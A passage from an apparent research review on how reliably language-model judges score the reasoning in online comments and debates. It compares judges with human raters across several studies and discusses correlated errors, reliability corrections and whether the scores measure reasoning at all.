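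| Answers to technical questions, scored singly | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge did much better on one set and no better on two others. Newer MiniMax models were not reliably better than older ones, and no judge was best on every set.

If a site's average score rises after it switches to a new judge model, the new model may be more accurate, but it may also have different biases or handle some kinds of comment differently. The software that extracts the scores may also misread the new model's answers. Having both models score the same few hundred comments would show the size of the shift. Finding out which model's scores are closer to human ratings would require people to rate the comments too.

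*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigated where 21 models differ as judges. The models chose the better of two chatbot answers in 50,013 pairs, and separately marked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed about an attribute 85.9% of the time. That figure excludes two models with severe position bias and any comparison in which a model's judgment depended on the order of the answers, so it describes the clearer cases.

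The researchers then estimated how much weight each attribute carried in a judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed from one judge to another, with an average correlation of 0.609. Two judges might therefore agree that comment B is courteous and that comment A cites a figure, yet disagree about which comment is better.

A site can avoid some of this disagreement by scoring criteria separately and setting the weights itself. Some will remain, because the judges agreed less about attributes closer to cogency. When they preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

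### Juries and shared errors

Another response to disagreement is to let several judges vote. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But judges tend to err on the same texts. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when every judge errs on exactly the same texts. For repeated votes by one model on the tricky pairs, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models.

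To predict a jury's accuracy, the researchers assumed that each text has its own probability of receiving a correct vote. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose two parameters depend on the judge's accuracy, p, and on ρ:

α = p × (1/ρ − 1)

β = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1)

With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.7, the majority of five votes is right about 81% of the time, so the four extra votes add only about one percentage point. On the tricky pairs, this model's predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

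Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main jury had ten members, formed by running five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The correlation between two members' errors averaged 0.206, so the effective number of independent votes was 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. This figure describes how precise the average vote is, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

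More accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of general pairs of answers, but their error correlation was 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On pairs about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average accuracy of 71%.

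Frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

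### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Models can agree with one another more than with people because they share errors. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, scores from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated at about 0.83 with each other and about 0.47 with people's scores. For essays by language learners, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found an average weighted kappa of 0.38 between model judges and 0.18 between those judges and human ratings.

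Neither result proves that the models share a blind spot. Careless human ratings would lower agreement with people but not agreement between models. Human raters may also follow conventions that the rubric leaves out, which could explain why nearly all the judges gave the essays lower scores than the human raters did.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much people agree with each other, to account for noise in human ratings. Five models and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of individual raters.

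| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If models and people measured the same quality with similar noise, the three figures in each row would be about equal. For acceptable language, the models agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but the models and people agreed much less. The gap was smaller for the task's requirements, which raters could check.

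Averaging several models' scores helped up to a point. For acceptable language, one model's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores. The average of five models reached about 0.38, and a third person's scores reached 0.43. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more similar models would raise the correlation to at most about 0.40. For invented content, the estimated limit is only about 0.01 below the human figure, so the claim that no group of models would match a person depends on a very small difference. For the task's requirements, two models were enough to match a person.

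*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 annotation studies and found, however, that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

### How noise lowers a correlation

A formula from the theory of psychological tests shows how much noise can hide. It uses reliability, which is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts, not from random error. If X is the judge's scores and Y is people's scores:

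observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Random error spreads out each set of scores without making the two sets rise and fall together, so it pulls their correlation towards 0. This effect is called attenuation. Suppose the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.9, people's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation is 0.8. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would give an observed correlation of only 0.67.

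Each reliability must be the reliability of the scores actually used. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67.

Dividing the observed correlation between a model and a person by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates the correlation without random noise. In the table from Mukherjee and colleagues, the correlation between two people estimates a person's reliability, and the correlation between two models estimates a model's. For acceptable language, the corrected correlation is 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.58. It is 0.67 for invented content and 0.83 for the task's requirements. Random noise therefore explains much of the low agreement between individual models and people, but not all of it.

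### Why repeat runs give the wrong reliability

The easiest kind of reliability to measure is the consistency of one judge across repeated runs, but this captures only the randomness in the model's choice of tokens. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that using one judge with one prompt cannot show how much the scores depend on either. Any effect of the prompt's wording stays the same in every run, so the calculation counts it as a real difference between comments.

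In the 2024 results, alpha depended heavily on what was compared. PaLM 2's alpha was about 0.98 between runs, 0.77 between prompts with expert and simplified definitions, and between 0.38 and 0.67 when compared with GPT-3.5. The table uses alphas like these as reliabilities for a hypothetical judge whose scores have an observed correlation of 0.40 with people's scores, which have a reliability of 0.5.

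| What varies when measuring the judge's reliability | Reliability | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| The wording of the prompt | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The reliability figure from repeat runs applies only to one model with one fixed prompt. A claim about how well language models in general can judge arguments requires measuring reliability across different prompt wordings and models.

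Even that reliability estimate is flawed, because the formula assumes that different raters' errors are independent. If every model overrates polite comments, their agreement about comment B counts as reliability. The corrected correlation then compares what the models' scores have in common with what people's scores have in common, so it still includes the models' shared bias toward polite comments. The correction also doesn't improve any score. A site that ranks comments uses the noisy scores it has, so the observed correlation is the one that describes its ranking.

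Reliability also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the answers varied. A reliability measured on a mixture of excellent and terrible comments would therefore be too high for a thread of mostly middling ones.

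## Agreement with human raters

How well a judge agrees with human raters depends on whose scores the researchers use and how closely those raters agree with each other. The same judge can look better than a human rater in one comparison and worse in another.

### Choosing the human baseline

Researchers can compare the model's scores with one person's scores or with the average of several people's scores. They can also check whether the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

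Suppose one person's scores for a set of comments correlate at 0.60 with the average opinion of a very large group, and the judge's scores correlate with that average at 0.75. If the errors are independent, the judge's scores correlate with that person's at 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the scores of two such people correlate with each other at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
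|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The judge and one person | 0.75 × 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The judge and the average of 15 people | 0.75 × 0.95 | 0.71 |

This judge matches the large group's opinion slightly better than the average of two people's scores, which would correlate with it at 0.73, and less well than the average of three, which would correlate at 0.79. A study could call the judge better than human because it agrees with a person more closely than a second person does, but that compares it with only a single rater. Using the judge would improve accuracy for a site that now relies on one moderator and reduce it for a research team that normally averages three coders.

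### Debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) applied two baselines to the same texts and got different rankings of the judges. The texts were 631 opening debate speeches averaging 614 words, far longer than most comments. Fifteen annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of its topic. Then 23 models, none newer than early 2025, rated the speeches under nearly the same instructions.

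To compare the models with individual annotators, the researchers calculated weighted kappa for pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced one annotator in each pair with a model and repeated the calculation. Some models matched the human level of agreement, and Qwen-72B exceeded it. Two smaller models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, did better than GPT-4o.

The researchers used Kendall correlation to compare each model's scores with the mean of all 15 ratings. Larger models generally had higher correlations, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still did poorly. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower correlation. Its scores were distributed more like people's, which raises kappa, but the larger model ranked the speeches in an order closer to that of the mean ratings.

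The stronger judges were also stricter, but not equally so for all speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as the annotators did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than the annotators did, so adding the same number to all its scores would not make them match the annotators' scores.

These results may overstate the judges' ability. Automatic systems produced 479 of the speeches, some by stringing together separate arguments, and telling such a speech from an expert's is easier than ranking two ordinary comments.

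A model that agrees with human raters on old texts may not agree with them on new ones. Five of the best model judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by human experts, but no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. The higher scores may be correct, or they may reflect a bias toward tidy prose over transcripts of people talking.

### The Stanford deliberation study

In a 2024 study, Gelauff and colleagues compared GPT-4 with groups of one, two and three people. Eight research assistants from their lab rated 30 statements, 15 by men and 15 by women, from online video discussions held in 2021. The assistants and GPT-4 saw the topic and everything said earlier on the same agenda item, then rated each statement from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

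| Criterion | GPT-4's average | People's average | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 2.50 | 3.14 | −0.64 (−0.98 to −0.34) |
| Novelty | 2.93 | 3.35 | −0.42 (−0.67 to −0.15) |
| Building on earlier statements | 4.03 | 3.79 | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Promise for later discussion | 4.10 | 3.79 | +0.31 (0.04 to 0.54) |

The justification criterion was only whether the statement included examples or anecdotes. GPT-4 may have applied that definition literally while the assistants also gave credit for other kinds of reasons, but the researchers did not test this. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4's justification ratings for a statement had an average variance of only 0.13 across five runs, and its ratings on the other criteria varied even less.

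The assistants often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − (average variance of the ratings for one statement) / (variance of evenly spread random ratings)

The r_wg statistic compares the variance of raters' scores with that of evenly spread random ratings, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The assistants' r_wg was 0.52 for justification, so their ratings of a statement had an average variance of 0.96 and were typically about one point from their mean. Agreement was lowest for novelty (0.45) and highest for building on earlier statements (0.61). These figures are not comparable with alpha, which estimates chance disagreement from the ratings people gave.

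The researchers compared GPT-4 with every possible single rater, pair and trio from the eight assistants. For each statement, they checked whether GPT-4's rating or the group's average was closer to the average of the remaining assistants. They left the group out of that average so that its members wouldn't be compared with themselves.

On all four criteria, GPT-4 was usually closer than a single assistant, but three assistants together were closer than GPT-4. Two assistants together were closer than GPT-4 on justification and further away on the other three criteria. One GPT-4 rating was therefore worth between one and two assistants' ratings for justification, and between two and three for the other criteria. The test penalised GPT-4 for rating strictly as well as for ranking statements in the wrong order, so correcting the 0.64-point difference might have improved its result on justification.

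The assistants also graded ratings together with their one-sentence explanations, without knowing whether a colleague or GPT-4 had written them. They gave GPT-4 clearly higher marks. This is weaker evidence, because a well-written explanation can make a doubtful score look reasonable.

Gelauff and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reliable annotator and used its scores to judge the effect of nudges. They compared sent nudges with withheld ones, and also compared 607 participants' statements after a nudge with the same people's other statements. The average difference was at most 0.022 points on any criterion.

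The 30 statements can't fully support that conclusion. They came from a single event in 2021, while the main comparison of sent and withheld nudges covered discussions on various topics from 2022 to 2024. The justification score would also not reflect a decline in the quality of people's reasons if they kept giving as many examples.

### Comments on YouTube and Twitter

*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on real comments. It used 3,862 comments that human coders had labelled, 3,132 from YouTube and 730 from Twitter, responding to videos from American news, partisan and satirical programmes.

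The coders recorded whether each comment was uncivil, responded to another user, or took a liberal or conservative position. They also recorded whether it was rational, meaning that it gave reasoning, background information or external evidence. These are yes-or-no labels, so the study tested whether a model could detect rational comments, not whether it could grade how rational they were.

The researchers compared more than 50 measures of four kinds:

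- word lists and formulas, such as a readability score
- classifiers trained on the words in the labelled comments
- BERT, an older language model, with further training on the labelled comments
- prompted language models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3.1

The study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, gives the language models' results on 3,089 of the comments. Most of these results came from a short prompt for each criterion, but the researchers also gave the larger Llama model longer prompts that followed the coders' instructions almost word for word. The table shows the results for rationality, with the last column calculated from the others.

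| Model and prompt | Share of rational comments that it found | Share of its "rational" labels that were correct | F1 | Share of all comments it called rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, short | 14% | 84% | 0.24 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short | 15% | 66% | 0.24 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, short | 19% | 80% | 0.30 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, short | 36% | 66% | 0.46 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long | 93% | 32% | 0.47 | 52% |

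The human coders called 18% of these comments rational. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B missed most of them. With the long prompts, it found nearly all of them but was wrong about two-thirds of the comments it called rational. The F1 scores were almost the same, but a researcher using the short prompt would report that a tenth of the comments were rational, compared with half using the long prompts.

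F1 scores should also be compared with a baseline. Labeling every comment rational would have given an F1 of 0.30, the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was still more useful, since most of the comments it labeled rational were rational, but it labeled very few that way. The next table compares the models with this baseline on every criterion, and its second column shows how well the human coders agreed with each other.

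| Criterion | Coders' alpha | F1, always "yes" | F1, GPT-4o | F1, GPT-4 Turbo | F1, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative position | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Liberal position | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Incivility | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Response to another user | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Rationality | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

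The models were much better at recognising a comment's political side than at recognising that it gave reasons. Human raters also found rationality the hardest criterion, with an alpha of 0.23. That figure excludes external evidence because too few comments contained any.

A rare category can lower alpha even when coders agree on most labels. In four of the studies repeated for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coders agreed on more than 85% of labels but had an alpha below 0.45. Rarity can't fully explain the low alpha here, because the coders agreed on rationality only 70% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably errors or debatable decisions by the coders.

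Simple formulas did worst on rationality. A reading-difficulty formula had an F1 of 0.33 on the 773 test comments, about the same as always answering "yes". A classifier trained on word counts reached 0.51 on the same comments, so it may have been as good as the best prompted model, although that model was tested on different comments.

Newer methods generally did better than older ones across all the criteria. *Can we Automatedly Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?*, a conference abstract on the study, reports that short Llama prompts did best overall. Even so, no method in the main comparison was right about more than 56% of the comments it labelled rational.

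Stolwijk and colleagues advise researchers to label some comments by hand even when the model needs no training data, and to choose the model and prompt whose output best matches those labels. They recommend choosing the prompt on one set of comments and testing it on another, because someone who tries many prompts may find one that fits a particular set by luck.

All four language models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated this test with current ones. Newer models might be considerably better at finding reasons, but their answers would still be compared with labels on which people barely agree.

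### Current models and the DQI

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used current models both to simulate debates and to score them. GPT-6 Sol played groups of six Korean citizens discussing policies such as housing support. The 35 debates had 630 turns in total, each two to four sentences long. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Sol scored every turn on three criteria from the DQI and on reciprocity, which is whether the turn responded to a specific earlier point.

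Two of the authors, both native Korean speakers, independently scored 105 of the turns with the same rubric and short written clarifications. They did not see the scores that the judges, Claude and Gemini, gave these turns. The table shows weighted kappa on the 105 turns.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
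| Common good | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Respect | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

On justification, at least one judge agreed with one of the people more closely than the two people agreed with each other. The two people agreed so little, however, that this is only weak evidence of the judge's quality. Their average justification scores were 1.36 and 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3. The judges' averages, 1.83 and 2.14, fell between those two, so either judge would seem generous compared with one person and harsh compared with the other.

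The judges differed from the human raters more consistently on appeals to the common good. Both judges gave higher average scores (1.21 and 1.48) than either human rater (0.93 and 0.59), so the choice of human rater can't fully explain the disagreement.

Raters who agree only weakly on single turns can still agree about a trend. Both people scored justification lower in the last round of the debates than in the first, and so did both judges when they scored all 630 turns. A researcher could therefore be more confident in the decline than in the score of any one turn.

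GPT-6 Sol gave its own debates an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two judges gave them 1.95. Whatever the cause, scores this close to the maximum do little to distinguish good turns from better ones. GPT-6 Sol's weighted kappa with the other judges on this criterion was only 0.11 and 0.08, so Jang and colleagues left its scores out of their main results.

GPT-6 Sol may have scored the reasons generously because it scores its own writing higher, or it may be lenient about anyone's reasons. Having it score debates written by another model would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report such a test. Its scores for the common good were close to Gemini's, so it was not equally generous on every criterion.

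Agreement on justification was also low for parliamentary speeches, where Liu and a collaborator reached a weighted kappa of only 0.12. But Kleiman and colleagues reported about 0.71 between GPT-5.2 and people for short science answers, where the rubric left less to interpretation. The simulated debates may also be unusually hard to tell apart because a single model wrote every turn. Real comments vary more, which would tend to raise kappa.

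### Other recent tests on comments

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested LLM judges on 1,400 human-written replies to hateful messages. Experts had scored the replies on four criteria. The criterion closest to cogency was coherence, which meant countering the message with specific and coherent arguments.

The best of 12 open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.19 and a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with the experts on coherence. These models are older, and the range of scores was unusually narrow. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or a 2 on the five-point scale, so the models had to make fine distinctions among replies that the experts considered weak.

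The researchers also had the models choose the better of two replies to the same message. Qwen's kappa with the experts' preferences was 0.25 when it compared the replies directly, and 0.35 when it scored each reply separately and the researchers counted the higher-scoring one as its choice. This comparison gives separate scoring an advantage, because the researchers also derived the experts' preferences from separate scores.

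Agreement can be much higher on other qualities of a comment. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine language models and a group of people rated comments on ten aspects of hate speech. The last column shows the average quadratic weighted kappa between a model's ratings and the median human rating.

| Aspect | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Kappa, a model and the median person |
|---|---|---|---|
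| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Dehumanising language | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Current models can therefore rate comments much as people do, at least for tone and hostility. Using the median also improves agreement, because it removes much of the noise in individual ratings. But good results on insults don't show that the same model can grade the reasons commenters give.

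Agreement also looks better when a study leaves out disputed texts, as the 2024 test on the Dagstuhl arguments did. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each response, and all five agreed on roughly a quarter of them. On that quarter, a model judge matched their answer 93% of the time when choosing between two options, but only 63% on a scale with more points. The judge's agreement with people was closely related to how much people agreed with each other.

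### Testing a replacement

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The paper found that models sometimes could, depending on the model and the prompt. The test needs only a modest number of human-labelled texts, but the same annotators must label all of them, which is impractical when many volunteers each rate a few comments.

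*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. For each comment in a random sample, it draws a fixed number of human ratings, then makes a second, mixed panel by replacing one with the judge's rating. It compares agreement within the two panels over many such samples, and supports replacement if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully worse. About 100 texts are often enough.

A site using the worked rubric could have three people score 100 comments on both criteria, which takes up to 600 human scores. It should check how well they agree before running the test. If they hardly agree about reasons, replacing one of them with a judge can't lower agreement much, so even a poor judge could pass. The site would then need to clarify the criterion, or decide whose standard it wants, before testing the judge again.

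## Whether the score measures reasoning

A judge could pass such a test and still not measure reasoning. If human raters and the judge all gave extra credit for fluent writing, they would agree closely and all be wrong. Treating the score as a measure of reasoning means accepting four premises:

1. The rubric captures good reasoning.
2. The judge applies the rubric, not some other feature that tends to accompany good reasoning.
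3. The comment and the context in the prompt contain enough information to apply the rubric.
4. The quality of the comment reflects the quality of the writer's reasoning.

A site that ranks comments needs only the first three, because its ranking is meant to reflect the reasoning in the text. A researcher who wants to know whether a discussion made people reason better also needs the fourth.

### The rubric

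The worked rubric rewards specific, relevant reasons and specific answers to opposing views. But good reasoners also do things that a single comment rarely shows, such as looking for evidence against their own position. A lobbyist who left out every inconvenient fact could still get a 3 for reasons. The best reply is to claim less for the rubric and take a 3 to mean only that the comment gives a fair reader enough reason to accept its claim, however the writer reached it.

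That reply works for single comments but not for whole discussions. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, had groups of five language-model agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies (panels of residents who debate public policy). The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. AQuA, which uses trained adapters instead of a prompted judge, scored their contributions almost as highly as people's. The groups did much worse on two other measures.

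| | Simulated groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average AQuA score | 2.939 | 2.980 |
| Gain in consistency between reasons and preferences | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Difference between members' views before the discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that difference | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The second row uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Before and after a discussion, participants rate statements about the topic and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the Spearman correlation between their ratings (ρ₁) and between their rankings (ρ₂). Then:

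DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |ρ₁ − ρ₂| over all pairs)

Suppose the shopkeeper and the parent disagree about the statements on the car proposal (a correlation of −0.6) and equally about the options (also −0.6). The gap is 0, so this pair scores 1, because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the reasons. Two other residents rate the statements almost alike (0.8) but rank the options much less alike (0.3). Their gap is 0.5 and they score 0, because they agree much more about the reasons than about the options.

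The simulated groups gained less than a third as much as people did, and the 95% confidence interval for their gain (−0.004 to 0.076) includes zero. They improved most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle and got worse on contested questions, such as one about begging in Uppsala. Their members' views started close together and moved slightly apart, while people's views started far apart and moved closer together.

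The gain may have been small because the agents already thought alike and had little to reconcile. Flechtner tested this in 60 further discussions by giving each agent a set of values drawn from real participants' answers. The difference between agents' views rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the DRI still did not improve.

AQuA may still have scored the contributions correctly, because it rates what each speaker says, while the DRI describes a whole group and relies on survey answers. The human figures also come from different events, the AQuA average from a European deliberative poll and the others from the 12 assemblies. But the study shows that a high average for justification and respect is weak evidence that a group has reasoned well together.

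### The judge

Well-argued comments are often fluent, so a judge could do well by rewarding fluency alone. Suppose that 50 of 100 comments are well argued, and that 40 of those are fluent, as are 10 of the other 50. A judge that calls only the fluent comments well argued will be right about 80 of the 100. If everyone then polishes their comments with a language model, all 100 will be fluent and the same judge will be right about only 50.

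Language models used as judges do confuse criteria to some extent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and mixed up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. A sensible explanation from the judge doesn't rule this out. The paper points out that studies of judges' explanations checked whether they were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected how the model reached its score.

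The best reply is that a site can test this premise directly by scoring altered comments, like the versions of B and C. Passing the test shows that the judge's scores don't depend on the altered features, though they may depend on others that nobody thought to change.

### Facts outside the prompt

A judge can't confirm comment A's claim that visits fell 12% from the comment alone. If good reasoning requires true premises, the prompt doesn't contain enough information to score the comment's reasoning.

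The 2025 Touché competition shows how badly judges can do on a criterion of this kind. Debating systems responded to a simulated user, and official annotators marked whether each response met each of four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice. Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs, Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear. Quality means being truthful and having evidence, not being good overall.

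Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, analysed 4,000 of these responses, which six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored. All six models were released by May 2025. Their scores for Quantity, Quality and Relation mostly correlated with one another at between 0.65 and 0.91. The table compares the models' F1 scores, measured against the official annotations, with those of a baseline that always answers "yes".

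| Maxim | Always "yes" | Six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.73 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Quality | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Relation | 0.87 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Manner | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.68 |

The judges averaged only 0.244 on Quality. According to the annotators, 24% of all responses met this maxim, but only 15% to 18% of those the judges approved did. A response that a judge approved was therefore less likely to meet the maxim than one picked at random.

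Much of this comes from one debating system, the organisers' simple baseline. All of its responses met the Quality maxim, and the published rates imply that they made up about half of all the responses that did. The judges, however, preferred the responses written by leading language models. The judges' prompt also included the topic, the argument and the response, but not the evidence that the debating system had retrieved, so they had to decide whether a response was well supported without seeing that evidence.

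More evidence would not have prevented every error. In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is round. The system was supposed to challenge this but gave further evidence for it. The annotators marked all four maxims as unmet because the system had argued the user's side, but all six judges marked all four as met, presumably because the response was accurate, relevant and well written.

Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend splitting Quality into factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. Splitting the score also answers the objection about missing facts. A site can have the judge score whether a comment's reasons would support its claim if they were true, and have a person or a separate system with access to sources check the facts. This score covers only part of good reasoning, but the judge has the information needed to assign it. Comment B would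 score higher under this criterion, because the judge would treat "experts agree" as true until someone checked it.

### The writer

Even a correct score for a comment may reveal little about its writer's reasoning. Many commenters leave out steps they have thought through, while others repeat an argument they read elsewhere. Language models further weaken the connection between score and reasoning. The writer of comment F ("Ban cars now!") could ask a chatbot to turn it into three paragraphs of specific reasons, and the score might rise from 0 to 3 without the writer having thought any more about cars.

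AI editing can also distort averages. If it adds one point to the scores of 30% of a forum's comments, the forum's average rises by 0.3, which a researcher could mistake for an improvement in public reasoning. Flechtner's simulated groups are an extreme case, because their contributions scored nearly as highly as people's even though no person had done any reasoning.

Many uses of the score don't depend on the writer. Readers benefit from a good argument whoever wrote it. In a randomised experiment, AI editing affects both groups, so it largely cancels out of the comparison unless the treatment changes how much people use AI. For instance, a prompt that asks commenters to give more reasons may lead some of them to use a chatbot.

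### Changed minds

One can also test the premises together by comparing the scores with something outside the text. If a judge's scores reflect argument quality, replies that change people's minds might be expected to score higher. ChangeMyView records which replies do this, because posters award a delta to replies that persuade them.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026), the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had to pick which of two replies to the same post had earned a delta. The table compares its accuracy on 800 pairs with that of other methods.

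| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Hand-made text features, such as word overlap and style | 63.8% |
| 29 features that language models identified and scored | 62.6% |
| Length of the replies alone | 59.3% |
| Asking the judge which reply won | 56.9% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the study doesn't establish that length is more accurate than the judge. But it gives no evidence that reading the arguments helped the judge more than counting the words would have.

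The discussions are old enough to be in the model's training data, so the judge might have memorised who won. To check, the researchers removed identifying details from 1,600 exchanges and asked the judge whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. They then asked again, naming the forum and explaining the delta. They assumed that a model that had memorised the outcomes would recall them more easily when told the source. Accuracy was 53.6% both times, with a difference of −0.1 points. The check isn't conclusive, because a model could recognise a text without being told the source. However, with accuracy that close to chance, memory can have helped only a little.

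*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a different task and found similarly weak agreement. Eight models played the original poster and said whether each reply had changed their view. Half of the 6,032 replies had earned a delta. Kappa between the models and the real posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, and each model was wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters.

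The wording of the task changed which errors the models made. When asked to answer as the original poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of mind for 37.6% of replies and missed a real one for 8.0%. When it was asked to judge the same exchanges as an outside observer, these rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. Its total error rate hardly changed, but a researcher would have reached opposite conclusions from the two wordings about whether the model is easy to persuade.

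Models and people were both more likely to accept long replies and replies with links, but they also differed in what persuaded them. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, while the models favoured replies with similar vocabulary. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded posters 42% of the time and the models only 24% of the time on average, although there were only about 60 such replies.

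These results are a good reason not to use a prompted judge to predict persuasion. They are weaker evidence about whether it can recognise reasoning, because a delta isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used language models to label replies with ten persuasion strategies and estimated how each related to winning a delta. A positive coefficient means the strategy is associated with more deltas.

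| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |

If users awarded deltas for cogency, logical reasoning should have a clearly positive coefficient. These figures need some caution, because a single coefficient is not a strategy's whole effect. The statistical model also lets each strategy's effect vary with a language model's forecast of the outcome. The forecasts came from Llama 3, released in 2024, and even after adjustment they were slightly less accurate than always predicting the average success rate.

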